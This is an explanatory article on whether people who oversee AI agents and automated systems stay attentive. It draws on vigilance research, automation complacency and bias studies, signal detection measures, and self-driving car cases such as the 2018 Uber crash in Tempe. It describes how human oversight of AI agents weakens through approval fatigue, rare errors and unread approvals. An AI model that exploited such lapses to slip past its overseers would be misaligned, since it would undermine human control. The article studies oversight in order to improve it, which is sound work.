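# Do Human Supervisors of AI Systems Stay Attentive? Evidence from the Workplace

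## What does it mean for a supervisor to stay attentive, and how can it be measured?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. A radiologist does this when she reads a head scan on which software has highlighted a possible bleed. A recruiter does it when looking over a machine's ranking of applicants, and so does the person behind the wheel of a self-driving test car. A programmer does it when deciding whether to let an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, commands or email) delete a folder. All of them are supervisors, whatever their job title, because others count on them to notice and stop an AI system's mistakes.

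*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Attention is part of monitoring. An overseer who spots an error but has no authority to halt the system has been attentive, even though they have failed as a safeguard.

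According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer is typically an expert in the subject or a specialist trained to detect AI failures. With AI agents, the overseer is often the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that such users pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, judging each step and trying to foresee its consequences. They add that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable.

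### Four ways to supervise

A supervisor can set limits in advance, approve each step, watch live, or review the result afterwards. Software developers, for example, use all four methods.

Supervisors set limits before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors work. One developer kept a running list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Limits require no attention while the agent works, but they only cover failures that someone anticipated.

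A supervisor who approves each step answers an approval prompt before the agent takes an action. Most coding agents also offer some form of auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without a prompt each time.

Watching an agent live means following its log of actions or its written reasoning and interrupting when something looks wrong. The developers whom Dhanorkar and her co-authors interviewed rarely did this. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Some found that correcting an agent midway did not work and had to stop it and start again.

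Review afterwards was what these developers talked about most. It includes reading the changed code and running tests. One developer read and approved every line. Two complained that each correction by the agent forced them to read everything again, since it might have changed other places too. (The interview study has co-planning, in which developer and agent draft a plan together, where step-by-step approval stands here.)

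People mix these methods. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, who could choose several answers. About 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52% check the result at the end, 51% set constraints in advance and 31% review changes step by step. About 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring. The high figure for interrupting seems inconsistent with the interviews, in which live watching was rare. Part of the explanation may be that people can interrupt an agent occasionally without watching it continuously.

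### Vigilance, complacency, bias and reliance

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare events over a long period of watching. A lifeguard at a quiet pool, for example, would spot a struggling swimmer in her first half hour but might miss one in her third. This decline in detection over time is called a vigilance decrement. Of the four ways to supervise, live watching depends most directly on vigilance. A person who answers forty approval prompts spread over a day faces a different problem, closer to boredom with repetition.

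Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. For example, a shop owner whose bookkeeping software misfiles one invoice in fifty might stop checking invoices after a few months without trouble. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and something goes wrong as a result. The last element is a problem because it excludes supervisors who check too little but happen to avoid harm. Some researchers therefore compare how often people check with an optimal rate. That seems better, though it requires working out the optimal rate for each job.

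Automation bias concerns the decision a person makes rather than how much they check. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, like a driver who obeys the navigation system and turns into a closed road. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, like a writer who overlooks a misspelt surname because the spellchecker did not mark it.

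Over-reliance is accepting AI output that one should have rejected, as when a traveller shows a waiter a mistranslated allergy warning. Under-reliance is rejecting output that one should have accepted, as when a customer dismisses a bank's correct fraud alert. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called these misuse and disuse. Both terms describe the outcome of a decision, not its cause. A person can read an AI's wrong answer with full concentration and still accept it because it is persuasive.

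### Why a supervisor misses an error

Suppose an agent introduces a bug while changing a payment program, and the developer approves the change. The approval has at least four possible explanations, and only one of them involves attention in the strict sense.

A developer who approves a request may not have looked at it. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about permissions at first, then found the requests much alike and "stopped caring". A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. When a long run of similar prompts leads people to approve requests without reading them, this is usually called approval fatigue.

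The developer may also have looked and been unable to see the problem. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into three questions: whether the overseer had the right information, could pick out the relevant cue, and interpreted it correctly. A supervisor can fail at any of these while watching closely. One developer described their grasp of agent-written code to Dhanorkar and colleagues as "very surface level" because someone else had written it. Supervisors can also lose skills they no longer practice because a machine does the work, which researchers call deskilling.

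Lack of time is a separate problem. Another of Salerno's interviewees described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". This person knew how to review code and knew they hadn't done it, so better concentration would not have helped much.

Finally, the developer may have judged, reasonably, that checking was not worth the effort. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check finds it, times the harm the error would do, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose the agent is wrong once in a hundred changes, a typical error takes an hour to fix, and a five-minute review would catch every error. The review then saves an average of 0.6 minutes of repair work, so skipping it is sensible. If the same error would corrupt a payroll and take a hundred hours to fix, the review saves an hour on average, and skipping it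 is reckless. One developer in the Microsoft interviews let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration, which looks like the first case. Merritt and her co-authors also note that moving attention from a very reliable aid to one's own tasks may be rational.

Whether a supervisor is complacent or reasonably trusting therefore depends on numbers that supervisors seldom know, most importantly the error base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the system is wrong. Experience is a poor way to estimate this rate when errors are rare. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks still has about a 13% chance of completing two hundred in a row without a fault.

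Researchers cannot tell from the record of a missed bug alone which of the four explanations applies, but they can partly distinguish them by changing one condition at a time. If the same developer finds the bug once the deadline is removed, the obstacle was probably lack of time. If the developer still cannot find it after being told there is one, they lacked the skill or the information.

### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to say "stop"

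Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe how well someone picks out rare events from a background of ordinary ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who oversee AI. Each case either contains a problem or does not, and the supervisor either stops it or lets it pass. Stopping a harmful request is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Stopping a harmless request is a false alarm. Approving a harmless request is confusingly called a correct rejection, meaning that the supervisor correctly rejected the idea that there was a problem.

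Two hypothetical supervisors each review the same 1,000 requests from an agent, 30 of which are harmful. The first refuses exactly those 30. The second refuses 30 at random without reading any. Since 3% of all requests are harmful, the second supervisor catches about one harmful request on average (3% of 30 is 0.9), lets the other 29 through and blocks 29 harmless ones. There is about a 40% chance that this supervisor catches none.

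Both supervisors approved 970 of 1,000 requests, a rate of 97%, which is near the 93% that Salerno and her co-authors cite for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An auditor who sees only the approval rate cannot tell perfect supervision from none. Overall accuracy is little better, because a third supervisor who approves everything is right 97% of the time, while the supervisor who refuses at random is right only 94% of the time.

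What separates the first two is the catch rate, the share of the system's real errors that the supervisor stops: 100% against 3%. But the catch rate needs a companion, since anyone can reach 100% by refusing everything. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the remedy. Imagine that every request leaves the supervisor with some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful requests look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the supervisor says "stop", so a high criterion means reluctance to intervene. If both groups spread out in bell curves of the same width, then

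d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The random refuser stops 3% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, so the two z-values cancel and sensitivity is zero.

A more ordinary supervisor might start the day by catching 24 of the 30 harmful requests and wrongly refusing 194 of the 970 harmless ones, but catch only 18 harmful requests in a similar batch later on. Any of three different changes would produce that drop.

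| State of the supervisor | Harmful requests stopped (of 30) | Harmless requests stopped (of 970) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 24 | 194 | 1.7 | 0 |
| More reluctant to say "stop" | 18 | 74 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Worse at telling harmful from harmless | 18 | 388 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Approves a quarter of requests unread | 18 | 146 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The catch rate is 60% in all three later states, and only the false alarms differ. The supervisor who has become more reluctant to refuse requests still tells good from bad as well as before, and may have chosen to refuse less because refusals annoy colleagues or hold up work. The supervisor who approves a quarter of the requests unread is the inattentive one, but the formulas wrongly show a mild loss of sensitivity together with a mild rise in the criterion. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research,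 Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn that when an observer stops attending for part of a watch, hits and false alarms both disappear, and the result is hard to distinguish from those two changes combined.

In many vigilance experiments, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a false-alarm rate already near zero cannot fall further, so growing reluctance to report a signal looks the same as failing sensitivity.

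### What each measure can show

In ordinary work nobody knows the catch rate, because nobody else usually finds the errors a supervisor misses. Researchers therefore plant known errors and count how many the supervisor catches. This is the most direct test available, and *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts tests of this general kind with checklists that ask questions such as whether a stop button exists. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and they are often more common. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which the share of targets varied from 2% to 36%, and both hits and false alarms rose as targets became more common. A test with a mistake in every fifth item will therefore probably overstate the catch rate in ordinary work. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few planted errors.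 A supervisor who stops 18 of 30 has a catch rate of 60%, give or take about 17 percentage points.

As the table shows, a catch rate can only be interpreted alongside the number of false alarms, but to count them, someone must confirm that each refused item was harmless.

Review time can show that a supervisor was inattentive, but it can't confirm that they were paying attention. A person who approves a 400-line change two seconds after it appears did not read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have studied it carefully or been on the phone. Gaze is a more direct measure of attention. Eye-tracking studies reviewed by Merritt and colleagues found that operators who missed a machine's failures had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed its work. But complacency persisted when other experimenters moved that display to the centre of the screen, so having the information in plain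 view is evidently not enough to prevent it.

Edits show that someone engaged with the output, though perhaps only superficially, and a lack of edits doesn't show inattention, because the AI may have been right. Override and approval rates are more useful when the AI's error rate is known. Suppose a system is wrong in 3% of cases. If its supervisors override it in 1% of cases, they missed at least two thirds of its errors. If they override it in 10%, they intervened needlessly in at least 7% of cases. An override rate of exactly 3% is consistent with anything from catching every error to overriding cases at random. Salerno and her co-authors argue that a long record of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so it isn't good evidence of what a person wants.

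Self-report is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. In the Salerno survey, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, yet 70% of the same respondents said, on a differently worded item, that they pay close attention to permissions. Merritt's team built a questionnaire on attitudes to monitoring machines and gave it to 475 people online. The answers correlated at −0.42 with complacency, but the team measured complacency by asking how often people would check a machine in imagined situations, so the correlation is between two self-reports. The team says that eye tracking would give stronger evidence. Self-report is more useful for learning why people skip checks. A log looks the same whether a developer skipped a check out of boredom or decided that it was not worth five minutes, so asking the developer is often the only way to find out.

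## What did earlier research find about people who watch machines?

Psychologists began measuring how well people watch machines because British radar observers were missing German submarines during the Second World War. On long flights over the Bay of Biscay, the observers missed more blips on their screens the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and clearly motivated. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993), a chapter in a US National Research Council book, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

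In 1948, Mackworth published the first results from the clock test, an imitation radar display he had built. A pointer moved around a blank dial in steps, and observers had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Some later studies found steeper declines. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that showed observers about 30 signals an hour. Detections fell from roughly 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

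Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A half-hour break or a telephone call during the session reduced or removed it, and so did telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Do observers see less or report less?

Researchers have argued for sixty years about how much of the decline comes from lost sensitivity, from growing reluctance to report a signal, and from lapses in which observers stop looking. In the 1960s Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only growing reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found falling sensitivity. John Swets reviewed the field in 1977 and mostly agreed with Broadbent and Gregory. He concluded that reluctance explained at least part of nearly every decline, and often all of it. In 1995 See and others pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity had fallen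 in the great majority of them.

That result may be partly an artifact of the near-zero false-alarm rates mentioned earlier. In 2016, Thomson and others avoided this problem by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal, and mixing in the names of other animals as decoys, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When only targets and decoys were counted, observers grew more reluctant to respond over time but were no worse at telling the two apart. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal instead, and found that sensitivity fell while reluctance and lapses both increased. When another team applied their method to a larger set of data, it found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity.

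Growing reluctance is therefore the best-established part of the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate still think it wrong to rule out lost sensitivity everywhere, and older experiments suggest that sensitivity may fall when events come quickly and the observer must compare them with a remembered standard. A developer does something similar when watching an agent's commands scroll past and checking each against a mental list of what the agent may touch.

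### Worn out or bored?

Researchers have two main explanations for why detection falls. One is that watching uses up mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. The other is that the task is so dull that the observer's mind wanders. The difference matters to employers because supervisors would need less to do if the first explanation is right, and more if the second is.

| What experimenters did | Prediction if resources run down | Prediction if the task is too dull | What happened |
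|---|---|---|---|
| Sped up the stream of events | Steeper decline | Gentler decline, if more events hold attention | Usually a steeper decline |
| Gave observers several displays | Steeper decline | Gentler decline | Steeper with three displays, but little or none with 6 to 36 signal sources |
| Interrupted with a telephone call | Little recovery, as a call is also work | Recovery | Recovery |
| Trained observers until the task became automatic | Gentler decline | No improvement | No decline |
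| Asked how demanding the watch felt | Demanding | Undemanding | Demanding, mainly from mental effort and frustration |

The evidence is split on whether attention lapses because monitoring is hard work or because it is monotonous, and some of it is ambiguous. A faster stream of nearly identical events is both more work and more monotonous. Staying with a boring task also takes effort, so reports of effort and frustration are consistent with either explanation.

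A cleaner test would vary demand and monotony separately, then measure how people perform on a new task. People whose mental resources have run down should do badly, while people who were merely bored should improve. Two experiments in *Vigilance and Target Detection* come close to this test, but their results conflict. Gluckman (1990) found that people who switched from two monitoring tasks to one did worse immediately after the switch than people who had done one task throughout, which looks like exhaustion. But Krulewitz and others (1975) found that observers who switched from a slow stream of events to a fast one did worse than observers who had faced the fast stream throughout. If depleted resources were the only cause, the slow start should have left them fresher.

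Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation is enough and that several causes often operate together. That seems right, so shorter shifts alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They also describe a third cause of the decrement, separate from fatigue and boredom. Observers often begin a session expecting more signals than there are. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer signals, including fewer of the real ones. Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this idea.

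### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Signal detection theory shows why a low error base rate makes a sensible supervisor more reluctant to say "stop". Let p be the error base rate. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a supervisor with sensitivity d′ should set the criterion at

c = (1 / d′) × ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

The first fraction inside the logarithm is the odds against an error. As errors become rarer, these odds grow, so the best criterion rises.

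For a supervisor with a sensitivity of 1.7, when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion depends on how common errors are. If half of all cases contain an error, the best criterion is zero and the supervisor catches 80% of errors. If one case in ten does, the best criterion is 1.3 and the catch rate falls to 33%. At one in a hundred, it falls to 3%. The supervisor is as attentive and skilled as before but needs much stronger evidence before objecting. Giving misses more weight can offset this. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at one in a hundred is zero again, and the supervisor should catch 80% of errors while wrongly stopping 20% of good cases. Few workplaces would tolerate that many needless stops, which may be why supervisors drift towards approving.

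Real observers do shift, but less than they should according to this formula. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images made to resemble X-rayed luggage missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports plant fictional weapons in the X-ray stream partly for this reason. The experiment mentioned earlier, with 2% to 36% targets, showed the same pattern. Its observers looked at a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger. They reported larger disks less often as the session went on, especially when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not fall.

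People also keep their early expectations after conditions change. Those whose first sessions contained many signals detected more in later sessions than those who had started with few, regardless of how often signals appeared in the later sessions. A supervisor who starts in a month with few problems may therefore learn to expect none, and may still expect none after the system gets worse.

### Why steady machines get less checking

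Rarity affects anyone who searches for something, but a supervisor also has a machine that does the searching and, usually, other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied the effects of this combination in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Their 40 participants flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

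After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose system varied. Some of the constant systems were consistently poor and others consistently good, so predictability seems to discourage checking, as well as an excellent record. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference.

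This last result distinguishes automation complacency from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers got worse at their only task, whereas the flight participants could monitor well but stopped when they also had manual tasks to do. People with several tasks have to divide their attention, and they probably shift it to steering because a minute of steering visibly improves the flight, while most checks of a fairly reliable machine find nothing. An error that nobody looks for often leaves no trace at the time, so nothing prompts people to check more. A machine whose reliability varies interrupts this process because people see failures again during its less reliable periods.

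### Missed events and wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes its design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention, while also responding to gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told students that the gauges were always correct but the aid could be wrong.

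Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented these rates as a warning for cockpit design.

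The aided students nevertheless did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events where the aid was right, but about 6 fewer of the 12 where it was wrong. The aid therefore improves results if all events matter equally, but worsens them if its mistakes are on the dangerous events.

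When asked afterwards, these students guessed on average that the machine had announced 81% of events, when it had actually announced 94%. They thought it overlooked nearly one event in five, yet they still missed 41% of the events it did overlook. Telling them the true error rate would not have helped, since they already believed it was higher. Students who said that the machine let them off-load responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions (correlations of 0.44 and 0.66).

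In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs followed as many wrong instructions and missed as many events as people working alone. An explicit warning about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events.

Results from pilots matter more than results from students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display showed a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, gives an error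 rate of around 55% in classic simulator studies when the information needed to catch the mistake was available.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The last claim is a little strong given Skitka's result, although students who had heard the warning still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. For example, a person who follows a false fire warning and a person who overlooks an unannounced fire have both failed to look at the other instruments.

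### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained why such failures should be expected in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which is about industrial operators. She argued that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People watch badly when little happens. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date grasp of the situation, and operators lose both when the machine does the daily work. The machine also tends to fail in unusual situations, which need more skill than routine ones. Automating more of the job therefore leaves the operator less prepared to take over when needed.

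Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, and *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The argument is persuasive that skills decline, but it doesn't establish how fast or by how much. A lawyer who still drafts one contract a week might lose very little. Automation may also still make the whole system safer, because a machine that rarely fails can more than make up for an operator who has become worse at handling its failures. Skitka's aided students are a small example of this. The argument is a strong objection, though, to any plan that assumes people will stay equally good at catching the machine's mistakes.

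### Is the decline as large in real jobs?

Most of this evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks. Critics doubt that the vigilance decrement is as large at work, where people move around, talk to colleagues and have something to lose. Klein and Feltmate admit that many of the experiments are somewhat unrealistic. To measure sensitivity well, for instance, researchers design tasks that provoke false alarms or require a confidence rating after every response, and few real lookouts work under such conditions.

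Mackworth's own results support the point about moving and talking. If a telephone call can undo the decline, it may rarely develop in an ordinary office. Jenkins (1958) found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. In the experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources, which resemble a control room more than a clock face does, performance declined little or not at all over several hours.

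High stakes seem to protect people much less. The radar observers were hunting submarines that sank Allied ships, and they still got worse, although long flights may have worn them down in other ways too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes soldiers who spent three hours on simulated sentry duty, standing in a foxhole and watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. The soldiers became slower to spot the silhouettes, and the researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less. This is an imperfect test of high stakes because the soldiers faced no real enemy.

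Performance may be poor even when it holds steady. Observers who monitored many signal sources missed many signals from the start. Laboratory tasks also tend to include far more signals than real work does. A supervisor may encounter one serious error a month rather than 30 signals an hour, and the rare-target experiments suggest that the lower rate would hurt detection. Laboratory studies therefore probably overstate how much people decline over a shift and understate the share of very rare errors they miss.

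The objection is weaker against the research on complacency. Parasuraman and his co-authors found that reliability had no effect when participants had nothing else to do, but a clear effect when they had other tasks. Real jobs involve many other tasks, so complacency could be worse in the workplace than in the laboratory.

### Software that explains itself

Most of these experiments used displays showing a signal or a short instruction, but a supervisor of an AI agent usually reads paragraphs of confident prose that may include reasons. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies because earlier reviews had mostly covered older kinds of computer-assisted decision-making.

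The rarity effect should apply to people supervising AI, since it depends on how often errors occur and how serious mistakes are, whatever form the output takes. Complacency should too, as long as the supervisor has other work and the software is usually right. The vigilance decrement applies least directly, because the machine sets the pace in the clock test, whereas someone reading an AI's report can slow down, reread a sentence or take a break. The decrement is still relevant to people who watch an agent's log live.

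Wrong advice might be more dangerous from fluent software than it was in the simulator. Skitka's students could check a gauge that was always accurate, but a person reading an AI-written summary often has no equivalent, and the explanation on the screen comes from the same system that made the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Software can easily produce both when it is wrong. But an explanation also gives the supervisor reasoning to check, and a flawed reason can reveal an error that an instruction alone would not.

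The classic experiments cannot show which of these effects is larger, and testing of AI agents has not shown it either. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined 240 documented testing practices. It lists a person's ability to supervise the system among the assumptions that AI agents weaken, but does not assess it because doing so would require experiments on human operators. Such experiments would have to let operators ask the system whether it is sure, which Mackworth's observers could not do.

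## What happened to people employed to watch self-driving cars?

Companies that develop self-driving cars have long paid people to sit in them and take over when the software fails. The job resembles the laboratory tasks in that failures are rare and the person must act within seconds. But it takes place on public roads, often with a camera pointed at the supervisor's face, so investigators can see where the supervisor was looking when something went wrong.

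### Google's commuters

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. Waymo, as Google's car project was later named, describes the trial in *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves and switched the software on once they had settled into a lane. They signed a promise to pay attention the whole time, and they knew they were on camera. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Google also warned that it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

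The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but they didn't keep the promise. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. In 2017 the company showed reporters videos of people napping, putting on makeup and handling their phones. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company gave up on the design a couple of days after the nap, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

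The company also doubted that an alert could solve the problem. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a government study in which some took up to 17 seconds. Even after taking over, drivers may not understand the traffic around them. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when automation switched itself off, drivers took shorter glances at the road and kept looking back at the instrument panel, perhaps to find out what had happened.

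Google's trial is weak evidence in some ways, because the published accounts don't give the number of volunteers or the share who misbehaved, and the company now sells rides without drivers, so it benefits from the story. But some volunteers stopped watching within weeks even though they had made a written promise, were being filmed, and would be the first to get hurt. An employer couldn't easily arrange conditions much better for keeping people attentive.

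### The crash in Tempe

Uber kept relying on a human backup. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV testing its self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

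| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, with the pedestrian now in plain view ahead | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Software registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
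| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Uber had built in the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms and to give the operator time to act if the danger was real. The software also did not brake hard to soften an impact if the hardest braking it allowed could not prevent the crash. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which could have interfered with Uber's radar, so only the operator was left to brake in an emergency. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the event with its system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

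The Uber operator's job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She had completed at least three weeks of Uber's training and had ridden this route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and inexperience as factors. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

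Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the speed limit to travel a third of a mile. It happened about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation.

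The show was already playing when the car reached the public road, so this was not a vigilance decrement. She could still respond promptly when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signaled that the software was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. The fatal failure came with no useful warning. Skitka's students missed unannounced events in much the same way.

### One operator instead of two

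Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each self-driving car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB objected that the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also said that the second person had helped watch the road and that their presence had reminded the driver to do the job properly.

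Uber could have noticed it too, because every car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use. Uber's policy was to dismiss operators for this, but it dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. At the end of 2017 she had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

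The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

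The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so she had little reason to expect a disaster on any given lap. Still, watching television for a whole trip is much more serious than checking the road slightly too rarely. The 18 violations suggest that she was not the only inattentive operator, but Uber kept records only of the spot-checks that found something, so nobody can calculate what share of operators were attentive.

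When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the speed to 25 mph. It also installed a camera system that alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor whenever the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Ordinary drivers over a month

Better figures come from volunteers who drove cars with partial automation, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks each. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) used cabin video coded by analysts to measure how much of their highway time these drivers spent eating, grooming, using a phone or touching the car's controls.

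| Drivers | Share of time distracted without automation, weeks 1–2 → 3–4 | Share of time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 → 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 → 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 who drove before any software update | 12.1% → 16.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% | 1.6 → 1.0 |
| 10 who drove after one update | 12.8% → 9.6% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| 9 frequent highway drivers, after two updates | 15.2% → 18.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% | 18.0 → 7.9 |

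The 20 earlier drivers were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. This looks like complacency growing as the drivers got used to the system. However, they used it for only 1.6 hours in total that fortnight, so a few long distractions, such as meals, could account for much of the rise.

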